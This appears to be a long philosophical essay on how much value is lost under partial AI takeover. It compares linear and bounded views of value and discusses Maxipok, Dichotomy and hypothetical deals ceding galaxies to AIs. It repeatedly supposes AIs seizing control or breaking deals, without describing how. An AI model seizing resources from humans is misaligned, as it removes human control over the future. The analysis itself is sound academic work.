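On a linear view, humans who keep a tenth of the resources keep a tenth of the value, so not every loss of control is a near-total loss of value. There is no threshold below which value drops sharply. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it scores above 0.5, but they note that going from 0.45 to 0.55 gains no more than going from 0.1 to 0.2.

A "small share" could mean one part in 20 or one part in 20 billion, and on a linear view the first is worth a billion times as much as the second. In Nesov's scenario, humans lose almost everything because their share is tiny. Someone who holds the linear view but expects the AIs to hand over a twentieth of the galaxies would have to put the loss at 95%.

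Linear thinkers should therefore be willing to bargain. Suppose that humans could either try to keep everything, with a 40% risk of extinction, or accept a safe settlement that gives 30% of the galaxies to AIs forever. If keeping everything is worth 1 and the AIs' galaxies are worthless, the settlement is worth 0.7 and the attempt 0.6. The linear view, which implies that confinement to Earth is almost exactly as bad as extinction, therefore also implies that humans should give up six billion galaxies for safety.

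They should also care much more about their chance of a substantial share than about securing a small one. A one-percentage-point increase in the probability of getting a tenth of the galaxies is worth 20 million galaxies in expectation, whereas guaranteeing humans the Milky Way is worth one.

### Do the best uses dwarf the rest?

Humans might also waste the galaxies they keep. In the formula $V = s\,h + (1-s)\,a$, a large human share $s$ adds little value if $h$, which measures how well humans use resources, is close to 0. Some philosophers suspect it would be, because the best uses of resources may produce enormously more value per unit than nearly all others.

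Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that, on a linear view, some arrangement of matter produces the most value per unit of resources, and a best possible future repeats it as often as possible. The arrangement might be a planet with a long history, or a brief moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Future beings could use the same resources in an astronomical number of other ways, so Moorhouse and MacAskill think it likely that few would come close to that value. Wealth, city sizes and citations of scientific papers show a similar pattern, with a few cases far above the rest.

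MacAskill is more cautious in *Beyond Existential Risk*, the 2026 paper from Forethought that he wrote with Assadi. They call the claim "Extremity of the Best" and give it a precise form. Let $D$ be the probability distribution of how efficiently future civilisations will use resources, assuming no extinction soon. From it they construct two narrower distributions:

- $D^\circ$ contains only uses at least 90% as efficient as the most efficient use in $D$.
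- $D^*$ contains only uses with positive value, and leaves out any that are at least 90% as efficient as the use at the 99.9th percentile of $D$.

The claim is then that

$$E[D^*] < \frac{E[D^\circ]}{1000}$$

or in words, that ordinary good uses are on average less than a thousandth as efficient as the best. If this is true, humans who keep every galaxy and use them all in ordinary good ways score below about 0.001. Humans who keep only 1% of the galaxies but find the best uses score about 0.01, at least ten times as much.

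MacAskill and Assadi warn against inferring that almost all uses of the galaxies will be worthless from the fact that almost all possible arrangements of matter are. Almost no possible arrangement of matter is a car either, but General Motors makes cars because it chooses what to build. The argument should instead compare the best uses with the likely ones, which people choose for reasons. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they mean likely uses, but they also appeal to the astronomical number of things that future beings could do. That appeal seems open to the same objection, since nobody would want to do most of those things.

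A "heavy tail" in efficiency, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve, isn't enough to establish the claim either. Suppose that the logarithm of efficiency follows a bell curve, and that the best uses are one in a million. If the standard deviation of the logarithm is 1, the best uses are about 70 times as efficient as the average ordinary one, and the claim is false. If it is 2, they are about 2,000 times as efficient, and the claim is true. Nobody can measure this standard deviation for civilisations that don't yet exist. The real distribution is also more complicated, because some uses have negative value, physical limits on computation probably cap the best ones, and some agents will deliberately aim for the best or the worst.

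### What people report about their best moments

The available evidence mostly concerns pleasure and pain, so it bears most directly on hedonism.

Some people report moments that seem vastly better than the rest of their lives. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up all his remaining years for a few hours of the joy of love. Dostoevsky wrote that a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life, or perhaps all of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that either man would have made the trade. In one preliminary survey, over half of respondents said that the most intense experience of their lives was at least twice as intense as the second most intense. If every step up a person's ranking of experiences doubled the intensity, ten steps would multiply it by about a thousand. But the survey asked only about the top step, and people may not mean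 anything exact by "twice as intense".

Research on perception suggests smaller differences. According to the Weber–Fechner law, the strength of a sensation rises with the logarithm of the stimulus, so each equal increase in sensation requires multiplying the stimulus by the same factor. Brightness, loudness and heaviness roughly follow this law, and there is some evidence that pleasant feelings do too. However, even if the law holds within each kind of experience, the kinds could differ enormously from each other. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that holding one's newborn twins might be less than twice as good as holding one newborn, but holding a newborn might be many orders of magnitude better than eating ice cream.

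MacAskill and Assadi also propose two choices. In both, one option is ten years that are continuously as good as the best experiences of your life. In the first choice, the alternative is a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, and otherwise ten years that feel neither good nor bad. In the second, the alternative is three days of the best possible experience, followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. If the best possible experience were much more than a thousand times as good as your own best moments, you should take the alternative both times. MacAskill and Assadi find the ten years of your own best experiences better or not clearly worse. The second choice is more informative because it involves no risk, so a dislike of gambling can't explain the answer.

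These answers are weaker evidence against the claim than they seem, because they compare the best possible experience with the best moments of a human life, while the claim compares the best uses of resources with ordinary good ones. If the best possible experience is 100 times as good as your best moments, and those are 20 times as good as what an ordinary use would produce with the same resources, then the best possible experience is 2,000 times as good as the ordinary use. You would still be right to turn down both alternatives.

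All this evidence also comes from humans, who didn't evolve to be happy. An animal can lose its whole reproductive future in minutes but can't gain nearly as much in that time, which would explain why it's so much easier to cause a person terrible pain than overwhelming joy. Minds built differently might feel joys at least as intense as our worst pains, and people who have never felt such joy may be poor judges of its value.

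Other theories of wellbeing give even less guidance. We would have to judge whether a being with vastly stronger desires gains more from satisfying them than a human does, on preference theories, or whether the deepest possible appreciation of the most beautiful possible object is worth more than a thousand ordinary sunsets, on objective-list theories. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that we should be agnostic about the claim, which seems right given how indirect the evidence is.

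Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that uncertainty is enough for their purposes, because if efficiency might have a heavy tail, the distribution we should expect has one. The later paper identifies a problem with letting the more extreme hypothesis dominate. Someone who gives some credence to a factor of a thousand should also give some to a hundred thousand and to ten billion. If the probability falls by much less than a factor of a hundred from each hypothesis to the next, the most extreme ones always dominate, and the expected value of the best use exceeds any finite number.

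Even if the claim is true, it doesn't necessarily make losing control worse. The value of the future would depend on how many galaxies go to whoever pursues the best uses, and humans with full control might not pursue them either. A future in which humans keep everything could then score below 0.001, in which case an AI takeover would destroy little value. The claim makes human control very valuable only if humans are much more likely than the AIs to find the best uses and care about them.

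### The gamble against utopia

On a linear view, a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a hundred billion happy people. Even defenders of linear views find this uncomfortable. The utopia stays within about one star system out of $10^{22}$, so it has around $10^{-22}$ of the value of a near-best future even if it uses that system perfectly. The gamble's expected value is about $10^{-5}$ of a near-best future, or $10^{17}$ times as much as the utopia. The gamble would still be better if its chance of success were one in a billion billion.

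Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that this can seem fanatical. Their main reply is that the obvious alternative, a bounded view, often doesn't help, because most bounded views either behave like linear ones over the range humanity can affect or are very hard to satisfy in some other way.

They also give a reason to distrust the feeling that utopia would be almost as good as anything could be. People tend to think their lives would be nearly perfect if they had some particular thing, and once they have it, they see how much better things could still be. People living in the common-sense utopia might see it the same way. But this explains at most why someone would overrate the utopia somewhat, and it's doubtful that anyone overrates it by a factor of $10^{17}$.

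Part of the resistance may come from a belief that nobody has the right to risk everyone's life on such odds. But a person can refuse to take a gamble and still think it is the better prospect. The objection is therefore only as strong as people's preference against the gamble when nobody has to choose and they consider only which prospect to hope for.

Someone who still prefers the utopia has to reject the linear view, but that preference implies only that the utopia's value is at least about 0.00001. So humans confined to one solar system could still have lost 99.99% of the future's potential value.

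### A short future

Another objection leaves the linear view alone and disputes the size of the future. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the future is not worth much in expectation if humanity faces a high risk of extinction in every century. If each century of human existence has value $v$, and the risk in each is $r$, the expected value of all future centuries is

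$$v \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} (1-r)^i = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

The future is worth about a thousand centuries like this one if the risk is 0.1% per century, but only four if the risk is 20% per century, which is about what many people who worry about these dangers expect for this century.

Thorstad argues against the idea that reducing the risk of catastrophe has astronomical value, but his model also applies to partial control. If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, humanity has only about one chance in five billion of lasting another 10,000 years. The nearest large galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so humans would almost certainly die out long before they could use it, and losing it to AIs would mean losing almost no value.

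Thorstad also considers futures in which each century is worth more than the last. In one version, value grows with the cube of time, as it would if settlers spread out in all directions at a constant speed. One can use his formulas to calculate how much humans would lose by staying at today's scale forever, assuming the risk is 20% per century either way.

| How value per century grows if humans keep control | Expected value, in present centuries | Fraction kept by humans who stay at today's scale |
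|---|---|---|
| No growth | 4 | 100% |
| In proportion to time | 20 | 20% |
| With the square of time | 180 | 2% |
| With the cube of time | 2,420 | 0.2% |

Even the last row is far from the one part in $10^{22}$ implied by a linear view and the assumption that humans will eventually use everything. How much humans lose by being confined to Earth therefore depends heavily on whether the risk stays high.

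The usual reply is that humanity is passing through a "time of perils" and will be much safer if it survives. Thorstad agrees that this would restore the importance of the far future, but only if the danger passes quickly and almost completely. Suppose someone cuts this century's 20% risk by a tenth, to 18%. If the perils last two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01% per century, the reduction is worth 160 times as much as the present century. If the perils last fifty centuries before the same fall, the reduction is worth about a tenth as much as the present century.

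Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at one in 10,000 over the next century, out of a total risk of one in six. Most of the danger comes from engineered diseases and misaligned AI, and a small colony on Mars would do little to stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth. Thorstad accepts that our distant descendants might be safer once they have spread across many star systems, but he expects that to take many millennia.

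Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI might end the perils. This is a large omission for the question of partial control, because the AIs that take control might also make civilisation last. Forethought doesn't discuss his model, but it describes how this could happen. AIs could store copies of themselves in many places and check later versions against the originals, which would keep their goals and institutions the same for as long as they wanted. Settlement of other star systems could also begin soon after such AIs exist, rather than after millennia. This doesn't guarantee that humans would be safe, but it is a reason not to assume that the risk stays at 20% in every century.

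The expected future is short only if one is also very confident that the risk will stay high. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the risk is a constant 20% per century, but gives a 1% chance that it falls to one in a million per century after two more dangerous centuries. Even if future centuries are no more valuable than this one, the 1% possibility adds the value of about 6,400 present centuries to the expected value of the future, while the 99% possibility adds only four. But in this reply a small chance of an enormous future outweighs everything else, and people who turned down the gamble against utopia may reject that here too.

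## The case that outcomes for the long-term future are graded

From his argument about astronomical waste, Bostrom derived Maxipok, the rule of thumb that anyone who wants to do good impartially should try to maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Maxipok divides futures into two groups and gives no weight to differences within each. Suppose that losing more than half of the possible value counts as a catastrophe, and that galaxies held by AIs are worthless. Under Maxipok, humans keeping 60% of the galaxies is then no worse than keeping them all, and keeping 40% is no better than dying out. If value is proportional to the number of galaxies humans keep, this leaves out a loss of eight billion galaxies' worth of value in the first case and a gain of the same size in the second.

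Some philosophers who care about the far future as much as Bostrom does think it should be judged by degrees instead.

### Smaller changes of course

In 2013 Nick Beckstead, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that Bostrom's reasoning supports a broader conclusion than Maxipok. If the future is vast, the most important effects of our actions are those on its long-run course. An existential catastrophe would change that course, but so would a permanent improvement in the quality of people's lives. Bostrom had given reasons to think that preventing catastrophe matters more than speeding up progress, but not that it matters more than every other lasting change.

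If Edison hadn't invented the light bulb, another inventor soon would have, so his work mostly brought progress forward. The US Constitution made a more lasting difference, because a different group of men could easily have written a different one, and the one adopted is hard to amend. Beckstead later gave an example closer to partial loss of control, in which a civilisation divides up the resources of space according to wealth, and the people who would use them well have less wealth than others. Civilisation survives, but fewer of those resources ever go to good uses, so the future is permanently some fraction worse than it could have been.

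Extinction is a far bigger loss than a future that is one millionth worse. But people usually have to compare a small change in the risk of extinction with a small change in how good the future is. If humanity will almost certainly survive, making the whole future a millionth better is worth about as much as reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million. Which to work on depends on how difficult each is and how many people are already trying.

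Bostrom replied that many changes already count as existential catastrophes, since getting stuck forever in a radically worse state is one. He agreed that the concept is most useful if "likely scenarios fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. If futures vary continuously, he wrote, the concept is less useful and people would need a more complicated calculation. But he also suggested that many good-enough civilisations would approach the best path over time. Beckstead answered that unless we are highly confident of this, the size of the future doesn't show that reducing existential risk matters more than other lasting improvements.

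### What "all or nothing" would mean

In a 2026 paper for Forethought, MacAskill and Assadi make Bostrom's two categories precise in a claim they call Dichotomy. According to Dichotomy, the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe will very probably be close to either zero or some high value, and nothing we do can lead to an outcome outside these two clusters.

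If Dichotomy is true, a partial loss of control can't lead to a partial loss of value. A permanent settlement between humans and AIs would have to leave the future close to its best or close to worthless, whatever share each side received.

Besides Dichotomy, Maxipok depends on the assumptions that we can meaningfully change the total probability of catastrophe and that differences within a cluster are tiny compared with the gap between clusters. MacAskill and Assadi grant both assumptions but argue against Dichotomy. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, had already distinguished avoiding roughly worthless futures from improving the futures in which humanity survives. If Dichotomy is true, improving those futures would add almost no value.

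The possibility of a permanent world dictatorship makes Dichotomy look doubtful. The dictator might want to do as much good as possible, as much harm as possible, or anything in between, and the value of the future would vary with those aims. MacAskill and Assadi still take three defences of Dichotomy seriously: that good enough civilisations converge, that value has an upper bound, and that the best uses of resources are far more value-efficient than the rest.

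### Do good civilisations converge?

Any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might eventually achieve 90% of it, much as an object passing a planet either escapes its gravity or gets pulled in. If so, small early mistakes wouldn't matter, because later generations would correct them.

MacAskill and Assadi doubt that progress is so reliable. An immortal dictator might discover what is morally best and not care. Even if moral beliefs were certain to change a person's motives, the dictator could avoid moral arguments to keep his existing goals. Even without a dictator, people might never find out what is best, might prefer to pursue their own interests, or might have made commitments they couldn't undo. Competition could push many societies in the same direction, but people who understood the pressure could cooperate to resist it.

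The best reason to expect convergence is that selfish desires may be much easier to satisfy than moral ones. Suppose a person's preferences have the form

$$U = f(x) + g(y)$$

where $x$ is what they spend on themselves and $y$ is what they spend on moral goals. Each additional unit of $x$ adds less than the one before, while each unit of $y$ adds about the same. For example, let $f(x) = \ln x$ and $g(y) = y/1{,}000{,}000$. The first unit spent selfishly matters a million times as much to this person as a unit spent on morality. But once they have spent a million units on themselves, further selfish spending adds less than moral spending. Someone with a billion units would therefore spend 99.9% of them on moral goals, despite caring so little about morality at first.

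This makes it more plausible that very rich people would pursue moral goals, but those goals might still be mistaken. For example, they might fill galaxies with temples to a god who doesn't exist. Some selfish desires may also be hard to satisfy, such as the desire to live as long as possible or to collect star systems. And if many people each want to be the richest person alive, their combined demand for resources has no limit, even though any one of them would be satisfied once they were the richest.

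One reader of *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers another reason to expect agreement. If people want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, they can share their evidence about morality and come to hold similar views. The reader admits that this doesn't work for people with fixed causes, since someone who wants to help chickens and someone who wants to help cows may agree about every fact and still want different things. The argument also relies on theorems about agreement among rational people, which usually assume that everyone starts from the same prior beliefs, and humans and AIs may not. Even if they did agree, they might be wrong.

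Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Beyond Maxipok* gives a subtler argument for two clusters that doesn't require most surviving civilisations to improve. Reaching a great future takes many correct decisions, and no civilisation is likely to make them all by luck. So nearly all great futures come from a process that reliably makes good decisions, and a process good enough to get most of them right will probably get almost all of them right.

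Suppose that a great future requires getting a hundred independent decisions right. A civilisation with a 90% chance of getting each one right has about one chance in 38,000 of getting them all right. If the chance for each is 99.9%, it succeeds about 90% of the time. A modest drop in reliability can therefore turn likely success into almost certain failure. But the argument also requires that a few mistakes ruin most of the value. The first civilisation would make about ten mistakes, and if each removed only 1% of the value, it would still keep about 90%.

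Cotton-Barratt makes an exception for universes divided among several groups. These make up most of the futures he expects to have a substantial fraction of the best possible value. He considers them unlikely, partly because groups can trade, and sets them aside. But they are the central case for the question of partial control, so someone could accept most of his argument and still think that losing a third of the galaxies to AIs would lose about a third of the value.

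### When several groups divide the galaxies

Even if the best uses of resources are a thousand times better than ordinary ones, the future can have middling value if humans and AIs divide the galaxies. Suppose that humans find and pursue the best uses, while AIs do nothing worthwhile. If value is linear in resources, a future in which humans control 30% of the galaxies achieves 30% of its potential value, and one in which they control 70% achieves 70%. Each galaxy achieves all or none of its potential value, but the total varies with the number that humans control.

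Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, the newsletter version of the summary, points out that individuals within a group can likewise divide their resources between excellent and poor uses. There is no reason to expect only extreme divisions. Slightly increasing the resources held by groups with better values would slightly improve the future.

Convergence is also less decisive if groups can hold their territory forever. Some groups may reach the best way of life while others never do, and if nobody can take territory by force, the groups that reach it won't end up controlling everything else.

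Another comment on the forum suggests why dividing resources among enough groups might seem to support Dichotomy. The differences between groups would average out, so almost every future in which civilisation survives would have a similar value. Suppose each group has an independent 30% chance of using its galaxies superbly and otherwise wastes them. With two equal groups, the future has a 49% chance of being worth 0, a 42% chance of being worth 0.5, and a 9% chance of being worth 1. With 10,000 equal groups, it is almost certain to be worth between 0.28 and 0.32. Adding the chance of early extinction gives two clusters, at 0 and about 0.3. The commenter concludes that avoiding extinction before the division would matter most, because the average would be hard to influence.

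But if better education, institutions or AI training raised each group's chance of success from 30% to 40%, the cluster would move from about 0.3 to about 0.4. Dichotomy requires that no action could do this. The groups also may not be independent. If AIs of the same design control a fifth of the territories, one mistake in their values could affect all those territories. The averaging argument is therefore weaker for a settlement between humanity and a few AI systems than for thousands of separate civilisations with unrelated values.

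Cotton-Barratt accepts that dividing the universe equally between a good civilisation and a worthless one would be an exception to Dichotomy. In his forum comments, he defends the weaker claim that most permanent changes away from the best futures leave less than 10% of those futures' value. This could be true even if some settlements with AIs leave half. Whether a particular settlement is an exception depends on what it divides, so we can infer little from the weaker claim about how bad partial loss of control would be.

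### Unsure which distribution is right

MacAskill and Assadi's other general argument is that we don't know whether civilisations converge or how resources will be divided, so we should average over different views of the future. Suppose you give a 50% chance to a view on which the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, and a 50% chance to a view on which every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Your overall probability that the future is worth between 0.1 and 0.9 is then 40%, so your combined view doesn't fit Dichotomy, even though the first view does.

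The size of this effect depends on your initial confidence. If you were 95% sure of the two-cluster view, the probability of a middling future would be only 4%. Uncertainty alone can't refute Dichotomy for someone who has strong reasons to believe it, but it makes the weakness of the three defences matter more.

MacAskill and Assadi also raise an objection to the averaging argument. The best futures might be much more valuable if Dichotomy is true than if it is false. Suppose they are worth 1,000 if Dichotomy is true, while the smooth view allows only values from 0 to 1. On the combined scale, every future is worth either about 1,000 or at most 1, so the values again form two clusters even though you are unsure which view is right.

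MacAskill and Assadi consider whether any of the three defences would create such a difference in stakes. Someone might think that civilisations will converge if there are objective moral truths, and that much less is at stake if there are none. They reply that objective moral truths wouldn't guarantee convergence, because people could ignore them or arrange never to learn them. They also see no good reason to think that the best futures are more valuable if value has an upper bound than if it doesn't.

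The objection has more force if the best uses of resources might be vastly better than the rest. Suppose the best uses are ten times as good as ordinary ones on one theory, and a thousand times as good on another. If we give ordinary things, such as avoiding a stubbed toe, the same value on both theories, the best futures are about a hundred times as valuable on the second. If we instead give the difference between the best future and a worthless one the same value on both, the best futures are equally valuable. Philosophers disagree about how to make such comparisons, and even about whether they make sense. Using ordinary things as the common standard also brings back the problem of ever more extreme theories dominating the average. Even if the extreme theory is true, groups can still divide the galaxies between the best uses and worthless ones.

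### Counting survival and quality together

If the future is graded, an action can help by making catastrophe less likely or by improving what happens if there is no catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi separate these effects with the formula

$$\Delta EV_x = (P_x - P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x - K_b)$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $x$ is the action under consideration, and $b$ is the baseline, in which one wastes the time or money that the action would use.
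- $\Delta EV_x$ is the change in expected value if one chooses $x$ instead of $b$.
- $P_x$ and $P_b$ are the probabilities of avoiding existential catastrophe under $x$ and $b$.
- $K_x$ and $K_b$ are the expected values of the future under $x$ and $b$, given that no catastrophe happens.

The part before the plus sign is the value of changing the risk, and the part after it is the value of changing the quality of a surviving future. If a catastrophe is worth 0, the formula simplifies to $P_xK_x - P_bK_b$.

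MacAskill and Assadi apply this reasoning to an imagined choice about bioterrorism, which they call Strong World Government. In this scenario, small groups can make weapons that might kill everyone, and the risk of extinction this century is 1%. A powerful world government would eliminate that risk, but it would permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable.

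Without the government, the expected value is $0.99 \times 1 = 0.99$. With it, the value is $1 \times 0.95 = 0.95$. The formula gives a gain of 0.01 from the lower risk and a loss of 0.05 from the worse future, for a net loss of 0.04. Someone following maxipok would choose the government anyway, because they would compare only the risks. The government would be worth having if the original risk were above 5%, or if the future under it were less than 1% worse.

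This example proves that Maxipok can give bad advice if futures are graded, but not that it often does. Bostrom called the principle a rule of thumb, and Cotton-Barratt objects that a rule of thumb should be compared with other rules that people could follow. He thinks MacAskill and Assadi show that better actions exist but don't give enough practical guidance for finding them. Another forum reader adds that rival countries might find it much easier to agree not to end the world than to agree on which values to make permanent. These are good reasons to keep using Maxipok for some decisions, but they don't show that a future in which humans keep 60% of the galaxies is as good as one in which they keep them all.

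### A deal that gives AIs a fifth

The settlement considered earlier removed all risk of losing everything, but a deal with AIs might only reduce that risk. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 30% chance that AIs will take over completely and leave a worthless future. Humans could instead make a lasting deal that gives the AIs 20% of all resources and reduces the chance of a complete takeover to 5%. Suppose also that the AIs do nothing valuable with their share and humans would use any resources they keep as well as possible.

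On a linear view, the future without the deal has an expected value of $0.70 \times 1 = 0.70$. With the deal, it is $0.95 \times 0.80 = 0.76$. The lower risk adds 0.25 and the lost resources subtract 0.19, so humans should accept. They could give up as much as 26% of the resources before the deal became worse than no deal. If they give up 20%, the deal is worthwhile as long as it reduces the chance of a takeover to below 12.5%.

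But "a fifth of control" could also mean influence over every galaxy. Suppose value is the product of five factors, as in the earlier model, and the deal gives the AIs the final say over diversity, one of the five, in every galaxy. If the AIs choose a level that scores 0.01, and humans get the other four factors exactly right, every galaxy has only 1% of its possible value. The deal is then worth $0.95 \times 0.01$, or less than 0.01, and humans should refuse it.

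Shared influence can be less destructive than this. The AIs might have a fifth of the weight in a single plan for all the galaxies, and humans four fifths. In the earlier example where human goods and AI goods both get harder to make in larger quantities, the best plan under these weights gives humans about 97% of what they could have had. The table compares the three deals with having no deal.

| What the AIs receive | Value if they don't take over | Expected value |
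|---|---|---|
| No deal | 1 | 0.70 |
| A fifth of the resources | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| A fifth of the weight in one shared plan | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Final say over one of five essential features | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two deals both leave humans with most of the influence over every galaxy, but one is the best option in the table and the other is almost as bad as extinction. So we can't reliably judge how much value is lost from the amount of influence AIs receive, unless we also know whether their part of the decision can ruin the rest.

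Maxipok would work fairly well for these deals, since it would count the last one as a catastrophe. It works less well for comparing deals that both leave humans with more than half of the value. Suppose the AIs offer to reduce the chance of a takeover to 4% instead of 5%, but ask for 45% of the resources instead of 20%. If only futures worth less than half count as catastrophes, Maxipok ranks the new offer higher because the risk is lower. On a linear view, the new offer has an expected value of about 0.53, which is worse than making no deal.

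The original deal's advantage is also small, so modest doubt about whether the deal will last could remove it. If the chance that the AIs eventually break the deal and take everything is more than about 8%, the deal's expected value falls below 0.70.

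## The case that a moderately good future keeps most of the value

The deals with AIs seemed to give up a lot of value because each lost galaxy took away as much value as the one before it. But someone might think that a future can be good enough, and that beyond some point more galaxies hardly matter.

The common-sense utopia described by Moorhouse and MacAskill is the natural test case. Its people can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they choose among many different cultures. Bargaining has replaced war, science advances without endangering anyone, the Earth is a natural paradise again, and animals and non-biological beings hardly suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill call the outlook on which this is enough "easygoing liberalism". On that outlook, it essentially matters that people get to live the lives they want, whatever they choose.

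People in the utopia don't need a second galaxy to be happy. Settling more galaxies would let more people live good lives, but one can still think the most important thing is that a flourishing civilisation exists at all, and that the billionth such civilisation adds much less value than the first. This would explain why few people would give up the utopia for a 0.001% chance of something larger.

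People who reject the outlook can still agree that the utopia would be wonderful. Moorhouse warns against picturing a future worth 0.00001 of the best as barren or hollow. Such a future could be far better than today's world, and all the joy, freedom and discovery in it would be real. Someone with a linear view can accept all of that, so defenders of the utopia need the stronger claim that it is worth a large fraction of the best future.

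### A curve that flattens

A simple formula for a bounded view, on which value levels off towards a ceiling, is

$$f(r) = \frac{r}{r + k}$$

where $r$ is the amount of resources that humans use well, and $k$ is the amount that takes them halfway to a ceiling of 1. Let $k$ be one star system's resources, and suppose for now that nothing outside the human share has any value, good or bad.

| Star systems that humans keep | Value on a linear view | Value on the bounded view |
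|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{-22}$ | 0.5 |
| 10 | $10^{-21}$ | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | $10^{-19}$ | 0.999 |
| $5 \times 10^{11}$ (about one galaxy) | $5 \times 10^{-11}$ | 0.999999999998 |
| $10^{20}$ (1% of the total) | 0.01 | $1 - 10^{-20}$ |

If humans keep 1% of the $10^{22}$ reachable systems, they lose 99% of the value on the linear view and about one part in $10^{20}$ on the bounded view. On the bounded view, they lose much of the value only if they end up with a handful of systems.

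A ceiling also makes waste almost harmless. If humans use their $10^{20}$ systems only a thousandth as well as possible, they still have the equivalent of $10^{17}$ well-used ones, far more than they need. So for anyone with a large share, it hardly matters whether the best uses of resources are a thousand times better than ordinary ones, though it matters enormously on a linear view. On the linear view, the discovery of other galaxies also cuts a perfect Milky Way's score to one 20-billionth of what it was, while with a ceiling it lowers the score by only two parts in a trillion.

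The results depend heavily on $k$. Humans who controlled 1% of the reachable universe would keep about half of the value if $k$ were 1% of the reachable universe, but only 2% if $k$ were all of it.

Someone who values the utopia at half the best feasible future needs a $k$ of about one star system. Someone who only prefers the utopia to the 0.001% gamble can accept any $k$ up to about 100,000 systems. At that upper limit, humans with one system keep about a hundred-thousandth of the value, while humans with the Milky Way keep all but two ten-millionths of it. So anyone whose values follow this curve and who turns down the gamble must think that one galaxy provides almost all the value. A different curve could avoid this implication, such as one that rises quickly at first and then keeps growing slowly in proportion to resources.

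### Giving up every galaxy but one

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to do whatever is morally right. If it discovers that this means creating the greatest possible balance of pleasure over suffering, it might convert the reachable universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so everyone would probably die.

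Bostrom suggests a compromise in which humans keep a small preserve, say the Milky Way, and the AI converts everything else to maximise pleasure. By his count, which is higher than Ord's, the AI would still get a hundred billion galaxies. He calls this nearly as great a good, "in fractional terms", as converting everything, and humans and animals could thrive in the Milky Way for billions of years. He says he would be inclined to prefer this compromise.

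The galaxies that humans give up in this example are full of bliss, so it gives little support to the idea that one galaxy is enough when the others go to waste. It is a better test of whether a loss should be measured as a fraction of the total. The mathematician Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, argues that it should not. He thinks the other galaxies are irrelevant to the choice, which affects only what happens in the Milky Way. The preserve might hold $10^{24}$ thriving beings where there could have been $10^{45}$ even happier ones. He compares Bostrom's reasoning to justifying a murder on the grounds that over seven billion other people are still alive. Haggstrom shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve but doubts that it is consistent with placing great weight on morality.

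A ceiling on value would give Bostrom the answer he needs. If a hundred billion blissful galaxies are already extremely close to the ceiling, one more adds almost nothing, so going without it is a tiny loss in absolute terms too. But anyone who gives this answer has to accept that how much a loss matters depends on what happens elsewhere. That is hard to accept in the murder case, since few people think a death matters less because the population is large.

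### Enough people, or enough for each person

Philosophers have proposed several views on which the value of a population is something other than the sum of what each life contributes. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, discuss many of them. Thomas Hurka introduced "variable value" views in 1983, and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng later discussed one of them. In the simplest version, the value of a population of $n$ people is

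$$V = \text{average wellbeing} \times g(n)$$

where $g$ rises ever more slowly towards a ceiling. While the population is small, extra people can matter almost as much as they would if one simply added up everyone's wellbeing. Once it is huge, little besides the average matters.

Average utilitarians go further and count only the average. Suppose ten billion people each have a wellbeing of 1, and we can either double everyone's wellbeing or create new people with a wellbeing of 1.5. If we add up wellbeing, creating people is better if we create about seven billion or more. If only the average counts, doubling is better however many people we create, because doubling raises the average to 2 and creating people always leaves it below 1.5. On this view, confining humanity to one planet could be an improvement if it made everyone there happier.

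"Good enough" standards give less support to a ceiling on total value than one might expect. Harry Frankfurt and Roger Crisp have defended versions of sufficientarianism, roughly the view that what matters is whether each person has enough. Tarsney and Thomas treat it as a special case of giving priority to people who are worse off, and on such views what each life adds to the total doesn't depend on how many others there are. The threshold applies to how well each life goes, so it gives no reason to think that a hundred billion people who have enough are nearly as good as a billion times as many.

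### A ceiling on the whole universe

Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most natural bounded view caps the value of the universe as a whole. They argue that such a view is linear in practice, because a small enough piece of any smooth curve is almost straight. If the universe contains vast numbers of alien civilisations, everything humans could ever do covers only a very small piece of the curve.

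Let $B$ be the resources that other civilisations use well, beyond human reach. With the earlier formula, humans who use $r$ well add

$$f(B + r) - f(B) = \frac{k\,r}{(B + k)(B + r + k)}$$

If $B$ is much larger than $r$, the denominator barely changes as $r$ grows, so what humans add is nearly proportional to $r$.

According to Tarsney and Thomas, the universe is at least 154 times as large as the part we could reach. The table shows the loss to humans who keep 1% of the reachable part, if the universe is exactly that large.

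| Fraction of the unreachable universe that others use well | Value that humans lose by keeping only 1% |
|---|---|
| None | One part in $10^{20}$ |
| One millionth | 1.5% |
| One ten-thousandth | 60% |
| One hundredth | 98.4% |
| All | 99.0% |

The objection therefore depends on the universe being rich in valuable life as well as large. Past life on Earth isn't enough. Tarsney and Thomas conservatively estimate that about $6.6 \times 10^{17}$ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, but a common-sense utopia that lasted a billion years, with lives of a century each, would contain $10^{18}$ people in a single star system. So the objection depends on alien civilisations, a hypothesis Tarsney and Thomas call entirely speculative. Alien civilisations would be less surprising in a much larger universe, and the universe's size has no known upper limit.

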